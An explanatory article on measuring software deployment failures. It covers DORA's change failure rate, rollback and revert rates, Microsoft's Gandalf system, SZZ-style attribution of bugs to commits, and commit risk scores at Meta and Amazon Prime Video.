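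Harvey advises teams not to let measuring delivery get in the way of improving it. Connecting several tools to get precise figures may not be worth the initial effort, and a team can start by discussing how its deliveries go. Sallin and colleagues consider a survey a reasonable baseline for teams that have not yet automated their deployments, since those teams have few automatic records. But a rough estimate cannot show a drop in the failure rate from 5% to 4%, and the noise in a small team's logs would also hide it.

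### Whether a low rate goes with a successful organisation

DORA set out to link IT performance to organisational performance, not to measure harm from changes. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* still says the metrics "predict organizational performance". This is prediction in the statistical sense, in that knowing how well a team delivers software helps you guess how well its organisation is doing.

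The claim concerns delivery performance as a whole, and the evidence for the change failure rate on its own is weaker. DORA left the rate out of its 2014 definition of IT performance, so any link it found that year between IT performance and organisational success is not evidence about failure rates. In 2025, the "high impact, low cadence" group reported strong products despite very unstable delivery. According to RedMonk, which counts Google among its clients, DORA also estimated that people who use AI more report both better organisational performance and more instability. A low failure rate may well help a business, but these findings show that organisations can report success without one.

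Relying on self-reports is another weakness. RedMonk asks whether developers are in a position to judge the effectiveness of a product or a whole team. When respondents rate both their team's delivery and the organisation's success, cheerful ones may also rate both too highly and gloomy ones may rate both too low. This would produce a correlation between the ratings even if delivery and success were unrelated.

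DORA's use of surveys can be defended against part of this criticism. Sallin and colleagues, citing an article by Nicole Forsgren of DORA and Mik Kersten, acknowledge that system data can leave out important matters that a survey can cover, such as a team's culture. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) also drew on more than 100 hours of qualitative data in addition to questionnaires. Benninghoff adds that one company has too few incidents to detect a modest improvement, but a survey of hundreds of companies can detect differences between them. A large sample reduces random error, but it does not reduce a bias that most respondents share.

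A correlation between good delivery and company success does not establish that good delivery causes success. A profitable company can afford better tools and more experienced engineers, so its success might explain its good delivery. To address this, DORA adjusts for differences between respondents. Its 2025 estimates compare two people who "share the same traits, environment, and processes". This removes the influence only of differences that DORA measured.

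Bundling also complicates DORA's other well-known claim, that speed and stability go together. If two teams merge equally many changes, each with a 0.5% risk of causing a failure, the team that deploys them one at a time reports a failure rate of 0.5%, and the team that deploys them 20 at a time reports about 9.5%. The faster team looks almost twenty times as stable, although its code is no safer and its users see about the same number of failures. This effect alone could produce some of the correlation between frequent deployment and low failure rates. Small deployments have advantages, since engineers have less code to search when something breaks, but the failure rate exaggerates those advantages.

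The correlation has also weakened as AI tools have spread. RedMonk reports that in DORA's 2024 data, AI use was associated with lower throughput and lower stability. By 2025, it was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. Harvey told TechTarget it was no surprise that throughput improved first, because there is always pressure to move faster. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to a greater volume of changes in teams that lack strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. On this account, speed and stability go together only in teams whose safeguards keep up with the number of changes.

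An experiment would give firmer evidence than another survey. Alenezi (2026), in *Auditable DevOps Automation via VSM and GQM*, calls DORA's metrics descriptive and sets out how a company could test whether an improvement to its delivery process works. The company would first calculate how much data it needs to detect the expected effect, then introduce the improvement for some teams and not others, at random if possible. If the trial measured the change failure rate, several small teams would have to pool their deployments, or it could last for years.

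## Rollbacks, reverts and tracing a failure to one change

Software can count rollbacks and reverts from the deployment log and version control without anyone deciding whether users suffered. Teams express the counts as two rates:

rollback rate = deployments rolled back ÷ all deployments

revert rate = merged changes later reverted ÷ all merged changes

The rollback rate has the same denominator as the change failure rate, and it was one of the five methods that Sallin and colleagues found for automating that metric. The two can still differ a great deal, because the change failure rate counts deployments that need urgent repair of any kind, while the rollback rate counts deployments after which an engineer or a tool restores the earlier version for any reason. The revert rate differs even more, because it counts changes instead of deployments and includes changes that developers reverted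 before any customer received them.

A team that calculates a revert rate must choose a time limit, such as 30 days after the merge, since nobody has had much time to revert a change merged yesterday. It must also account for reverts of reverts. Suppose a developer merges a change, reverts it, and then restores it by reverting the revert. Version control holds three commits, and later commits undid two of them. Counting reverted commits would give a revert rate of 67% for a single change that is back in place.

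### Four cases

Suppose the online shop merges 200 changes in a month and releases them in 40 deployments, including hotfixes. Four things go wrong, or seem to:

- Orders drop on a Friday afternoon, and an engineer reverts that day's checkout change as a precaution. The real cause is a fault at a bank, and the code was harmless.
- A change miscalculates tax. The same deployment converted the order database to a new format, so the engineers cannot easily roll back, and they fix the fault forward with a hotfix.
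- A new panel of recommended products makes pages very slow. A developer turns off its feature flag, which, as AWS points out, works "without rolling back".
- A deployment of twenty changes crashes the checkout, and the deployment tool restores the previous version. Engineers trace the crash to one change, revert it, and deploy the other nineteen the next day.

| Case | Harmful changes | Rollbacks | Reverted changes | Failed deployments |
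|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary revert | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fix forward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature flag off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rollback of twenty changes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rate | 1.5% of changes | 2.5% of deployments | 1% of changes | 7.5% of deployments |

Of the three metrics, only the change failure rate includes all the harmful events, and only if somebody records the slow pages as a failure. The revert rate of 1% is close to the true share of harmful changes, 1.5%, by coincidence, since one of the two reverted changes was harmless and two of the three harmful changes were never reverted.

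The rollback is also a poor guide to individual changes, because it undid all twenty changes in the deployment at once. If the shop marked every one as faulty, it would be wrong about nineteen of them.

Rollback and revert rates also depend on a team's habits. If a team starts putting every new feature behind a flag, it will need fewer rollbacks and reverts even if its code fails as often as before, because it can turn off a faulty feature instead. Comparing two teams by rollback rate therefore partly compares how they prefer to fix failures.

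### How software decides to stop a deployment

At many large companies, a program makes the first decision to undo a deployment. AWS's *Automate rollbacks for Amazon ECS rolling deployments with CloudWatch alarms* describes a simple version for ECS, a service that runs containers. The customer sets an alarm on measurements such as processor use, memory use or response time, and the alarm triggers a rollback if the new version performs worse than an established baseline. If the new version never starts properly, a separate mechanism called the circuit breaker marks the deployment as failed and restores the last one that completed.

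Kayenta, a tool developed by Google and Netflix, analyses a canary release statistically and gives it a single score based on metrics the user has chosen, such as error rates and memory use. SiliconANGLE (2018) contrasts this with the usual practice at the time, in which an engineer judged from graphs and logs whether the new version would work.

Tracing a failure to one deployment is harder when many are under way at once. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft does this in Azure, its cloud business, where more than 300 deployments take place every day. About 45% of Azure's clusters (groups of machines) receive several deployments a day, and machines also fail for unrelated reasons such as faulty hardware. Microsoft's system, Gandalf, therefore has to determine whether something is wrong, which deployment is responsible and whether the damage is bad enough to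 stop that deployment.

Gandalf begins by collecting health signals, including crashes, reboots and failed requests. It groups similar error messages into more than 2,000 types of fault. For each type, it forecasts the number of faults in the next hour, based on the previous 30 days. A forecast works better than a fixed limit because the normal number of faults varies. For example, customers create more virtual machines on weekdays, so more of their requests fail then. If the actual count differs from the forecast by more than four standard deviations (a measure of its usual variation), Gandalf treats it as an anomaly.

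The next step is to find the deployment responsible. A fault on a machine counts as a vote against each component deployed there shortly before it, and as a veto for each component deployed there shortly afterwards, since a deployment cannot cause a fault that precedes it. Gandalf adds up the votes over four periods: one hour after deployment, 24 hours, 72 hours, and all the time since. It then calculates a score for each pairing of fault and component:

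score = Σ *w*ᵢ × log((*P*ᵢ − *B* + 1) / (*B* + 1))

Here *P*ᵢ is the number of votes in period *i*, *B* is the number of vetoes, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of the period. The weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so faults soon after a deployment count the most. Suppose a component has 30 votes in the first hour. With 2 vetoes, the fraction for that hour is 29/3, and its logarithm is positive. With 28 vetoes, it is 3/29, and the logarithm is negative, because the fault was almost as common before the deployment as after it.

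Gandalf also checks where the faults occurred, which is similar to comparing a canary with a control group. It calculates the share of affected machines that received each component. In Microsoft's evaluation, it ignored components with a share below 80%. Gandalf attributes the faults to the remaining component with the highest score, and it gradually gives older deployments less weight so that an old bug does not hide a new one.

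Finally, a classifier trained on past deployments and feedback from the teams responsible uses the number of affected machines, clusters and customers to produce a "go" or "no-go" decision. A "no-go" stops the deployment from spreading and opens a ticket with the evidence, but Gandalf does not roll anything back itself.

Gandalf runs a fast analysis that takes about five minutes and covers faults within an hour of deployment. A slower analysis takes about three hours and covers 30 days, so it can find delayed faults. In one case, an update to a network component began crashing operating systems a day after it was deployed, and Gandalf identified the update even though many others were under way in the same clusters.

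People can overrule Gandalf's decisions. When it stopped an update to the service that manages computing resources, the responsible team insisted that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager let the update continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage. The team then investigated more thoroughly and found that its update had caused the failures.

### How accurate the alarms are

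The precision of such a system is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall is the share of bad deployments that set off an alarm. Li and colleagues report that in 2018 Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs on Azure's host machines, with a precision of 92.4%. This implies roughly 13 false alarms.

They report 100% recall, meaning only that no bad deployment caused a high-impact outage. A bad deployment that did less damage could have gone unnoticed without lowering the figure.

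In more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that handle customers' requests to create and manage machines, Gandalf raised 39 alarms. Two were false, and two real problems went undetected. Precision was therefore 37/39, or 94.9%, as the paper reports. The paper gives recall as 99.8%, but by the usual definition it is also 94.9%, because Gandalf caught 37 of 39 real problems. You get about 99.8% by dividing the deployments without a missed problem by all 1,200, but almost any system would score well on that measure when bad deployments are rare.

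These are still strong results. Gandalf blocked 99.2% of suspicious deployments to host machines before they reached the main production stage. Blocking deployments this early widens the gap between the rollback rate and harm to users. If engineers rolled back all the suspicious deployments, they would all count toward the rollback rate, although fewer than 1% had reached the main production stage.

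### How the alarm threshold changes the rollback rate

Whether a deployment is automatically rolled back depends on both the code and the sensitivity of the alarm. Suppose a company makes 1,000 deployments, of which 50 are bad, and rolls back any deployment whose error count exceeds the baseline by a chosen number of standard deviations. The error counts of good deployments are normally distributed around the baseline. Those of bad deployments have the same spread, but their mean is three standard deviations higher.

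| Threshold (standard deviations) | Bad deployments rolled back | Good deployments rolled back | Rollback rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 22 | 6.4% | 66% | 84% |
| 3 | 25 | 1 | 2.6% | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.8% | almost 100% | 16% |

The rollback rate falls from 6.4% to 0.8% although the software is the same. The company with the lowest rate would also do the most harm, because 42 of its 50 bad deployments would reach all its users.

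Monitoring more signals also makes false alarms more likely. If Gandalf's 2,000 fault types varied independently and normally, at least one would exceed a threshold of two standard deviations in practically every hourly check, even if no deployment was at fault. At four standard deviations, this would still happen in about 6% of checks. This is one reason to combine a high threshold with the tests of timing and location.

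Microsoft lets teams adjust the sensitivity by giving each fault type a weight from 0 to 100, with 1 as the default. A disk team might give 10 to an error that usually indicates a bug, while another team might give 0.01 to a timeout that often occurs for no important reason. When Li and colleagues removed the custom weights for newly introduced faults, recall, the share of bad deployments the system stopped, fell by 73.2%, while precision fell by only 1.8%.

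The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Teams with few engineers often prefer fewer false alarms, while teams that run critical services may insist on catching every failure. When Microsoft had to update millions of machines quickly to protect them from Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, it set Gandalf for extremely high recall and accepted more false alarms. The rollback rate could therefore have risen during that period without Microsoft's code getting worse.

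### From a failed deployment to a faulty change

Even a correct rollback identifies only a deployment. Attribution is the work of deciding which of its changes, if any, caused the failure.

If one of twenty changes caused a fault that is easy to reproduce, engineers can find that change by binary search. They test a version with only the first ten changes, see whether it fails, and repeat the process on the half that must contain the faulty change. This takes at most five tests.

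Many failures are not caused by a single faulty change. Suppose one of the shop's developers starts storing prices in cents instead of euros, while another merges a new page that expects euros. Each change works without the other, but together they make the page show prices a hundred times too high. Mockus and colleagues consider such conflicts a typical source of failures at Meta, because no developer fully understands how a change will affect the rest of a large system.

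In Meta's records, engineers can name several changes as the trigger of one SEV, and one change can trigger several SEVs. If the two pricing changes together trigger one SEV and a third change triggers three more, three changes have triggered four SEVs. Among 1,000 changes, that is 0.4 SEVs per 100 changes, but only 0.3% of changes triggered a SEV.

Records that link outages to the changes that caused them are rare. Mockus and colleagues knew of only one earlier publication in which a development team had marked the changes that caused its outages. Researchers at Meta use such records to train models that score new changes for risk. To calculate a simple baseline for one of these models, Abreu and colleagues assumed that changes cause all SEVs (serious incidents), although some have outside causes.

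The change that triggers a failure may not be the one that contains the mistake. In one Azure region, Gandalf stopped an update to the disk service because of a compatibility bug, which the update had exposed but another component had introduced earlier. In a similar case, a faulty update deleted an important folder but caused no immediate trouble. Faults appeared when a later operating system update tried to use the folder, and Gandalf attributed them to that later update. A person who records triggers could easily make the same mistake unless they investigate far enough back.

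### Blaming the commit that last touched the repaired lines

Most researchers do not have records like Meta's, so they work backwards from bug fixes. Their standard method is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It first finds commits that fix bugs, usually by matching version control with a bug tracker. For each line that a fix deleted or modified, it then uses version control to find the commit that last changed that line before the fix. Finally, it discards commits that could not have caused the bug, such as most of those made after someone had reported it, and treats the rest as the ones that introduced it.

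Suppose the shop fixes its negative prices by rewriting the line that subtracts the vouchers. If the voucher change was the last to touch that line, SZZ correctly identifies it as the cause. But if a colleague has since renamed a variable in the line, SZZ identifies that harmless edit instead. Later versions of SZZ are designed to ignore cosmetic edits and reorganisations of code.

SZZ has no line to trace if the fix only adds code. The shop, for example, could have fixed the fault by adding a line that stops the total from going below zero. Researchers call such fixes ghost commits. Lyu, Kang and colleagues found in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) that they make up 17.47% of fixes in the Linux kernel. Lyu, Shi and colleagues report in *AgentSZZ* (2026) that in a further 7.20% of fixes, the faulty commit is in a file that the fix does not touch. SZZ cannot trace these either, which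 rules out almost a quarter of fixes.

For many years nobody could measure the accuracy of the SZZ method well. Evaluations usually relied on researchers inspecting the results by hand, often judging code they had not written, according to *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021). Rosa and colleagues instead collected fixes in which the developers had named the commit at fault.

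The Linux kernel provides far more such cases. Since October 2013, its developers have marked repairs with a "Fixes:" line that identifies the faulty commit, and other developers check this line during code review. The 2023 Linux study used 76,046 of these pairs of repairs and faulty commits to test six versions of SZZ, and all had precision and recall between 0.40 and 0.60.

Tools based on large language models have recently done much better. *LLM4SZZ* (2025) uses a language model to assess the suspect commits, with extra context where that helps. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, gave an AI agent the fix and the full history of every file the fix changed. The agent picked out short, distinctive strings, such as function names, and searched the history for them. The table shows the results for 200 Linux fixes. The F1 score combines precision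 and recall into one number that is high only if both are.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SZZ (2005) | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LLM4SZZ (2025) | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| AI agent (2026) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The agent scored 0.82 on 100 fixes published after its language model's training data ended, so its success was not due to having seen the answers in training. The best combination of agent and model scored 0.86 on these fixes, at $0.38 per fix. Risse and Böhme examined 13 wrong answers. In four, the faulty commit was in a file the agent had not been given. In three others, they suspected that the Linux developers had named the wrong commit.

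The original SZZ could give a company a plausible failure rate even if most of the changes it flagged were not faulty. Suppose 50 of the company's 10,000 changes are faulty and the company knows about every fix. At a recall of 0.60, SZZ finds 30 of the faulty changes. At a precision of 0.49, it also flags about 31 changes that are not faulty. The estimated rate is 0.61%, not far from the true 0.5%, because the missed changes and the false positives partly cancel out. But anyone who used the list to judge a particular flagged change would be wrong about half the time.

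The real error is probably larger, because these tests start from commits known to be fixes. Lyu, Kang and colleagues cite research by Herbold and others, who found that about half of the "fixes" SZZ identified were not bug fixes, mostly because developers had labelled improvements as bugs. SZZ also missed about a fifth of the actual bug fixes.

Bugs are also much more common than incidents. Mockus and colleagues note that in some projects more than 75% of changes count as "bug" changes, but only a tiny fraction relate to problems that customers experience. They warn that heuristics that blame earlier changes to the same files may have "extremely low" accuracy.

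Git's standard revert message identifies the commit that was undone, but that commit may have been harmless. A forward fix is better evidence that something was wrong, but it does not identify the change responsible. If engineers end an incident by switching off a feature flag and never repair the code, SZZ cannot trace the failure because there is no fix to start from.

### Starting from the incident

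Companies usually need to find the faulty change before anyone has written a fix. Kapel, Cruz and colleagues (2024) studied this problem at ING, a Dutch bank with more than 15,000 developers, in *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes*. They examined 91,000 changes from the second half of 2022, along with the incidents in ING's two highest priority levels. The bank's internal regulations require metrics for its change failure rate and for the number of incidents "(probably) caused by IT changes".

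ING's engineers link changes to incidents by hand, and about 1% of changes had such a link. The true share is unknown because engineers under pressure to restore a service often leave the link out. Incident records mentioned roughly 4,000 changes, but about 700 of them fixed the incident rather than causing it, so counting every link would have recorded those fixes as failures.

In the bank's records, the ratio of incident-causing changes to other changes jumped from the usual level of about 1% to 13% on 6 November 2022, because the bank ran a disaster recovery exercise that simulated a major incident to test how well it would cope.

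The researchers then tested methods for finding missing links. The simplest was to assume that the most recent change before an incident had caused it. This was correct in only 9.8% of the 153 cases they tested, even though every incident had occurred within an hour after the change that caused it. The cause was among the five most recent changes in only 35.3% of cases. An earlier study at IBM had reported 30% and 52% for the same method. Kapel and colleagues attribute the lower figures at ING to the rapid pace of change there.

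Results improved when the researchers ranked changes by additional features, such as whether the same team handled both the change and the incident and how many words the two descriptions shared. The top-ranked change was the cause in 22.2% of cases. A similar ranking at IBM had been right 58% of the time.

A second method relied only on shared words and gave more weight to rare ones. It found 57.59% of the known links in a test set (its recall), but only 11.62% of the links it proposed were among the known ones (its precision). A third method combined the shared words with the other clues in a machine learning model. Its precision was 52.15% and its recall was 47.98%, which seemed a large improvement.

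ING's engineers then judged some of the unrecorded links that the last two methods had proposed. They confirmed nine of the 37 from the method based on shared words and none of the 12 from the machine learning model. Most of the false links connected unrelated parts of the same application, such as a problem with access to a machine and a change to a messaging system.

The samples were small and came from one department. With only 12 cases, a method that was right 20% of the time would have about a 7% chance of getting none right. The engineers also saw only unrecorded links, which are probably harder to find than the recorded ones in the earlier test. Even so, a method with a precision of about 50% on unrecorded links would be very unlikely to get all 12 wrong. A company that tests an attribution method only on links its engineers have already recorded may greatly overestimate how well the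 method will find the rest.

Faults can spread from one service to another, so the service that sets off the alarm may not be the one that changed. *ChangeRCA* (2024) argues that existing methods for detecting bad changes often miss the faulty change because they ignore this spread, and proposes a system that accounts for it when several changes are suspect.

Microsoft's Orca has the more modest aim of giving the on-call engineer a short list of commits that may have caused the problem. It uses the description of the problem as a query to search recent commits. If customers report that an email filter has stopped working, Orca looks for commits that changed code with similar names. It also searches commits from earlier versions of the software, because the faulty commit may have gone unnoticed in one of them. In Microsoft's evaluation, this wider search raised the number of faulty commits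 that appeared in the top ten from 33 to 37.

The wider search also brought in more commits that hadn't caused the failure, so the faulty one tended to appear further down the list. Microsoft partly corrected this by adding a model that estimates how risky each commit is. The model moved faulty commits back up the list but didn't change how many were in the top ten. An engineer still has to read the suspect commits and decide which of them, if any, caused the problem.

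## Commit risk scores: how they are built and what they have achieved

A commit risk score is a model's estimate, made before release, of how likely a change is to cause an incident. Earlier models rated whole files or modules, which is useful because faults cluster. Audris Mockus and colleagues reported that 3% of the code in telephone switching software accounted for over 90% of the faults customers encountered. Scoring each change can be more precise, since editing a comment is harmless even in a risky file. Mockus and David Weiss published an early model that scored changes at Bell Labs in 2000, and researchers later worked on the problem at the phone maker BlackBerry (2012) and the games company Electronic Arts (2022). Mockus later helped build Meta's Diff Risk Score, which has by far the most published evidence of any commit risk score.

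### How Meta builds its score

Meta developed the score to relax its code freezes, which are periods when a company stops most changes, either because an outage would be especially costly, as in the holiday shopping season, or because few engineers are on duty to repair one. At first, Meta's release engineers decided what to freeze. Later, experts in each area listed the folders they considered risky, but the lists treated every change to a folder alike and were hard to adjust to hold back 10% of changes instead of 30%. With a score, Meta can hold back any percentage of changes by setting a threshold. Changes that score above it are held until someone approves or alters them, which is called gating.

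A commit risk model learns from past changes labelled as harmful or harmless. Meta takes the labels from its incident reviews.

The model Meta used in production until at least 2024 was a logistic regression, which calculates a probability from a weighted sum:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

Here *p* is the estimated probability of an incident, each *x* is a measurement of the change, and each *b* is a weight fitted to past changes. If a yes-or-no feature has a weight of 0.7, a "yes" doubles the odds of an incident, because e^0.7 is about 2. Abreu and colleagues list about a dozen features, which Meta selected from almost 100 candidates:

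- **Size:** the lines added and deleted relative to the size of the file, and whether the change creates new files.
- **Spread:** the number of files in the change, and the number of people who have edited them.
- **History and importance:** whether an earlier change to the same file or folder caused a SEV, and whether the file belongs to a critical service.
- **Existing code:** the complexity of the files and their programming languages.
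- **Author:** whether the author created the file, and how many changes the author has merged before.

Many of the candidate features were highly correlated, so Meta could keep one from each correlated group without losing much accuracy. It preferred features that software could calculate immediately and developers would understand.

None of these features describes what the new code does. A change that only adds comments can get a high score because the same file once caused a SEV, while a coding mistake that regularly breaks production can get a low one. Abreu and colleagues therefore tried language models, which can take the code itself as input. Their best model, iDiffLlama-13B, was based on CodeLlama, a publicly available model for writing code. Meta trained it further on its own code and on past changes, then fine-tuned it to predict risk, in four steps:

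1. Take the title of a past change, its test plan (the commands the author ran to check the code) and the edited lines, and put special markers around them.
2. Add a "1" at the end if the change caused a SEV and a "0" if it did not.
3. Train the model to predict this last symbol.
4. For a new change, leave the symbol out and look up the probabilities the model assigns to "0" and "1" as the next symbol.

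If the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "1" and 0.7 to "0", the risk score is 0.3. Abreu and colleagues thought that asking a chatbot to write down a score would be unreliable, because a model without a consistent idea of risk might rate two similar changes very differently.

A score of 0.3 does not mean that the change has a 30% chance of causing an incident. Only 0.23% of the changes in the training period caused a SEV, so a model could have been right almost every time by always answering "0". To prevent this, Meta resampled the training data so that it contained only five harmless changes for every harmful one. The model therefore learned from data in which one change in six was harmful, whereas in the later test data it was about one in 600. You can correct for this by multiplying the model's odds by the ratio of the real odds to the training odds. For a score of 0.5, which means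 odds of 1, this gives

1 × (305/180,747) ÷ (1/5) ≈ 0.0084,

or a real risk of about 0.8%, provided the model's probabilities were accurate on the resampled data.

For gating, only the order of the scores matters. Mockus and colleagues describe how Meta sets a threshold by scoring three to six months of past changes and finding the value that, say, 20% of them exceed. Meta can then gate more or fewer changes without retraining the model. In 2024 Meta had three levels, gating the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends, 10% when an incident would have a medium impact on users, and 50% at times such as Black Friday. The author of a gated change could wait for the freeze to end, make the change less risky or ask for an exception.

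Adams and colleagues count thresholds from the safe end of the ranking, so a threshold of P5 lets only the safest 5% of changes through. This can be confused with "gating 5%", which holds back only the riskiest 5%.

### How many incidents the score catches

The capture rate is the share of incident-causing changes that gating holds back, or its recall. If Meta gated 5% of changes at random, it would capture about 5% of the incident-causing ones. Abreu and colleagues compared their models on 181,052 changes from July to early October 2023, of which 305 caused SEVs. All the training data was older, as it would be in real use.

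| Method | Captured by gating 5% | Captured by gating 10% | Captured by gating 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| StarBERT, an older type of language model | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| iDiffLlama-13B before fine-tuning on risk | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

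The language models did worse than the regression until Meta fine-tuned them on risk. iDiffLlama-13B then did better than iCodeLlama-34B, a model more than twice its size, probably because iDiffLlama's earlier training had included code changes as well as finished code.

With 10% of changes gated, the best language model captured 129 incidents and the regression captured 85. With 50% gated, the figures were 270 and 258, a small difference that could partly be luck. The language model also did better in another part of Meta, whose changes it had not been trained on. With 10% of changes gated there, it captured 39.4% of 160 SEVs, compared with 26.3% for that organisation's own regression.

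Those tests are now more than three years old, and the 2026 papers don't fully describe the current model. Liu and colleagues used a version based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, but for accuracy they cite the 2024 result of just over 40%. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, also published in July 2026, still describe the score as based on iDiffLlama. Meta's software can work with several language models, so both descriptions may be right. To illustrate how the score works, Adams and colleagues give the example of catching 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% of all changes. That would be much better than 42.3%, but it is not a test result.

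A capture rate also covers only incidents caused by code changes. In August 2025, Meta described these as the "plurality" of its SEVs, meaning the largest group but not necessarily a majority. Configuration changes, which alter a system's settings rather than its code, cause another large group, and Meta has started building separate models for them.

### Why nearly every gated change is harmless

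The base rate is the share of all changes that cause an incident. In the 2023 test, it was 305 of 181,052 changes, or 0.17%. If Meta had used the best model to hold back the riskiest 5% of these changes, it would have stopped about 9,050, including about 80 that caused incidents. The other 8,970 or so, over 99% of those held back, caused no incident.

Precision, the share of gated changes that would have caused an incident, follows from three numbers:

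precision = base rate × capture rate ÷ share gated

| Share gated | Changes gated | Incidents caught | Precision | Incidents missed | Risk of an ungated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,053 | 80 | 0.88% | 225 | 1 in 760 |
| 10% | 18,105 | 129 | 0.71% | 176 | 1 in 930 |
| 50% | 90,526 | 270 | 0.30% | 35 | 1 in 2,600 |

Precision is so low mainly because incidents are rare. Even a model that caught all 305 incidents by gating 5% of changes would have a precision of only 3.4%, because the other gated changes would be harmless. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* (Abreu, 2024) gives this rarity as the reason for optimising recall instead of precision. Even if the current model catches 60% of incidents by flagging 10% of changes, 99% of the flagged changes will be harmless at the 2023 base rate.

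Low precision is acceptable if false alarms take little time to handle. At the 5% level, Meta would gate 113 changes for each one that would have caused an incident. If an engineer spends 15 minutes rechecking each change, that is about 28 hours of work per incident, a small burden compared with an outage that affects millions of people. But this assumes that the engineer finds the fault. In these tests, "captured" means only that the harmful change was among those gated. If its author merges it unaltered on Monday, it will cause the same incident then. Mockus and colleagues say weekend freezes are mostly meant to delay incidents in this way, because more engineers are at work on Monday to deal with them.

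A change in the riskiest 5% is about five times as likely as the average change to cause an incident, but the chance is still below 1%. A high score is therefore not proof that a developer wrote bad code.

The low end of the ranking is more useful for decisions about single changes. The safer half of the changes contained 35 of the 305 that caused incidents, so one in 2,600 changes in that half caused an incident. Meta can let such changes through during a freeze at little risk, and it now also uses low scores to help decide which changes can skip human review. Adams and colleagues count about 20 features at Meta that use the score, including one that helps decide which late fixes to add to a mobile release.

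### Amazon Prime Video's model

Amazon's streaming service also freezes all deployments during major live events such as NFL games. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) built a model that would let engineers keep deploying low-risk changes during these freezes. The model uses no information about a change's author or the project's history, partly to protect developers' privacy and partly so that it works on new projects.

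The model has 28 features, all describing the change or the files it touches. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, measures features such as the number of lines and how deeply conditions are nested. Ordinary code checkers count violations of style rules. The features then go into XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

Kurup and colleagues report an average recall of 0.83 and an average F1 score of 0.81 across datasets from Prime Video and open-source Apache projects. On the Prime Video data, recall was 0.788 and precision was 0.926. By these figures, the model flagged about 127 of 2,980 changes, or 4.3%, and 117 of those were harmful. Meta's best model in 2024 captured 26.2% of harmful changes by gating 5% of changes, so Amazon's model appears to catch three times the share of harmful changes with about a hundred times the precision.

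Much of the difference in precision comes from the share of risky changes in the test data. The Prime Video dataset contains 149 risky changes and 2,831 safe ones, a base rate of 5%, which is 30 times Meta's. Kurup and colleagues chose this ratio because about 5% of Prime Video's production commits lead to an incident that requires a formal review. If the model still caught 78.8% of harmful changes and flagged about 0.33% of safe ones at Meta's base rate, then in 100,000 changes it would catch 133 of the 168 harmful ones and flag 331 safe ones. Its precision would fall from 93% to 29%. The same calculation lowers precision on the Apache data from 69% to 7%.

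Even 29% would be far better than Meta's 0.9%. The base rate does not explain the higher recall, but the way Kurup and colleagues tested the model may explain some of it. They divided the data at random into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. The model could therefore learn from a change made in June and be tested on one made in May, which is impossible in real use. The 149 risky commits also came from only 100 code reviews, so closely related commits could have ended up in both the training and the test data. Kurup and colleagues say that a chronological test is still to come.

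The results for simpler models are another reason for caution. With Amazon's features, a logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.145, compared with 0.846 for XGBoost. At Meta, by contrast, Mockus and colleagues found that many kinds of model performed about as well as logistic regression. A gap as wide as Amazon's could mean that risk depends on complicated combinations of features, but it could also arise if the test data contained near-duplicates of changes XGBoost had trained on. Prime Video has not yet used the model for deployments. It plans first to run the model silently during live events and compare the predictions with what happens.

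### Whether large changes are riskier

Kurup and colleagues conclude that the amount of code in a change is a "noisy" predictor of risk. When they removed all features measuring volume, such as lines added and deleted, the F1 score went from 0.846 to 0.848. Volume features alone gave 0.565, while features of the code's structure alone gave 0.809. At Meta, by contrast, what Mockus and colleagues call churn was the third-strongest of 14 predictors, after whether a file had been involved in an earlier SEV and whether it belonged to a core service.

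The two findings conflict less than they seem, because the companies measured different things. Amazon's researchers averaged their measurements over the files in a change, so a change that adds ten lines to one file has the same average as one that adds ten lines to each of fifty files, although the second is fifty times as large. Meta's definition of churn is unclear, because Mockus and colleagues describe it in one place as the number of lines changed and in another as the total length of the files that the change modifies. If they used the second definition, Meta's result concerns the size of existing files, which Amazon counts as structure.

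Volume also had some predictive value at Amazon. Its F1 score of 0.565 is well above chance, since flagging changes at random would score below 0.1 at a base rate of 5%. Volume may add little once the model has the other features. The evidence does not give developers a reason to stop splitting large changes.

### Why more reviewers can predict more risk

In the model that Mockus and colleagues fitted to Meta's changes, predicted risk was higher for changes with more reviewers and for changes that touched files with better test coverage (the share of a file's lines that automated tests run). One sentence in their paper gives the opposite sign for coverage, but coverage raises the predicted risk in both their table of results and their explanation.

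This does not mean that reviews and tests cause incidents. Experienced engineers can often tell which code is dangerous, and they review and test it more. These precautions make it safer, but often not as safe as code that was simple to begin with. The difficulty of the change is a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the scrutiny and the outcome.

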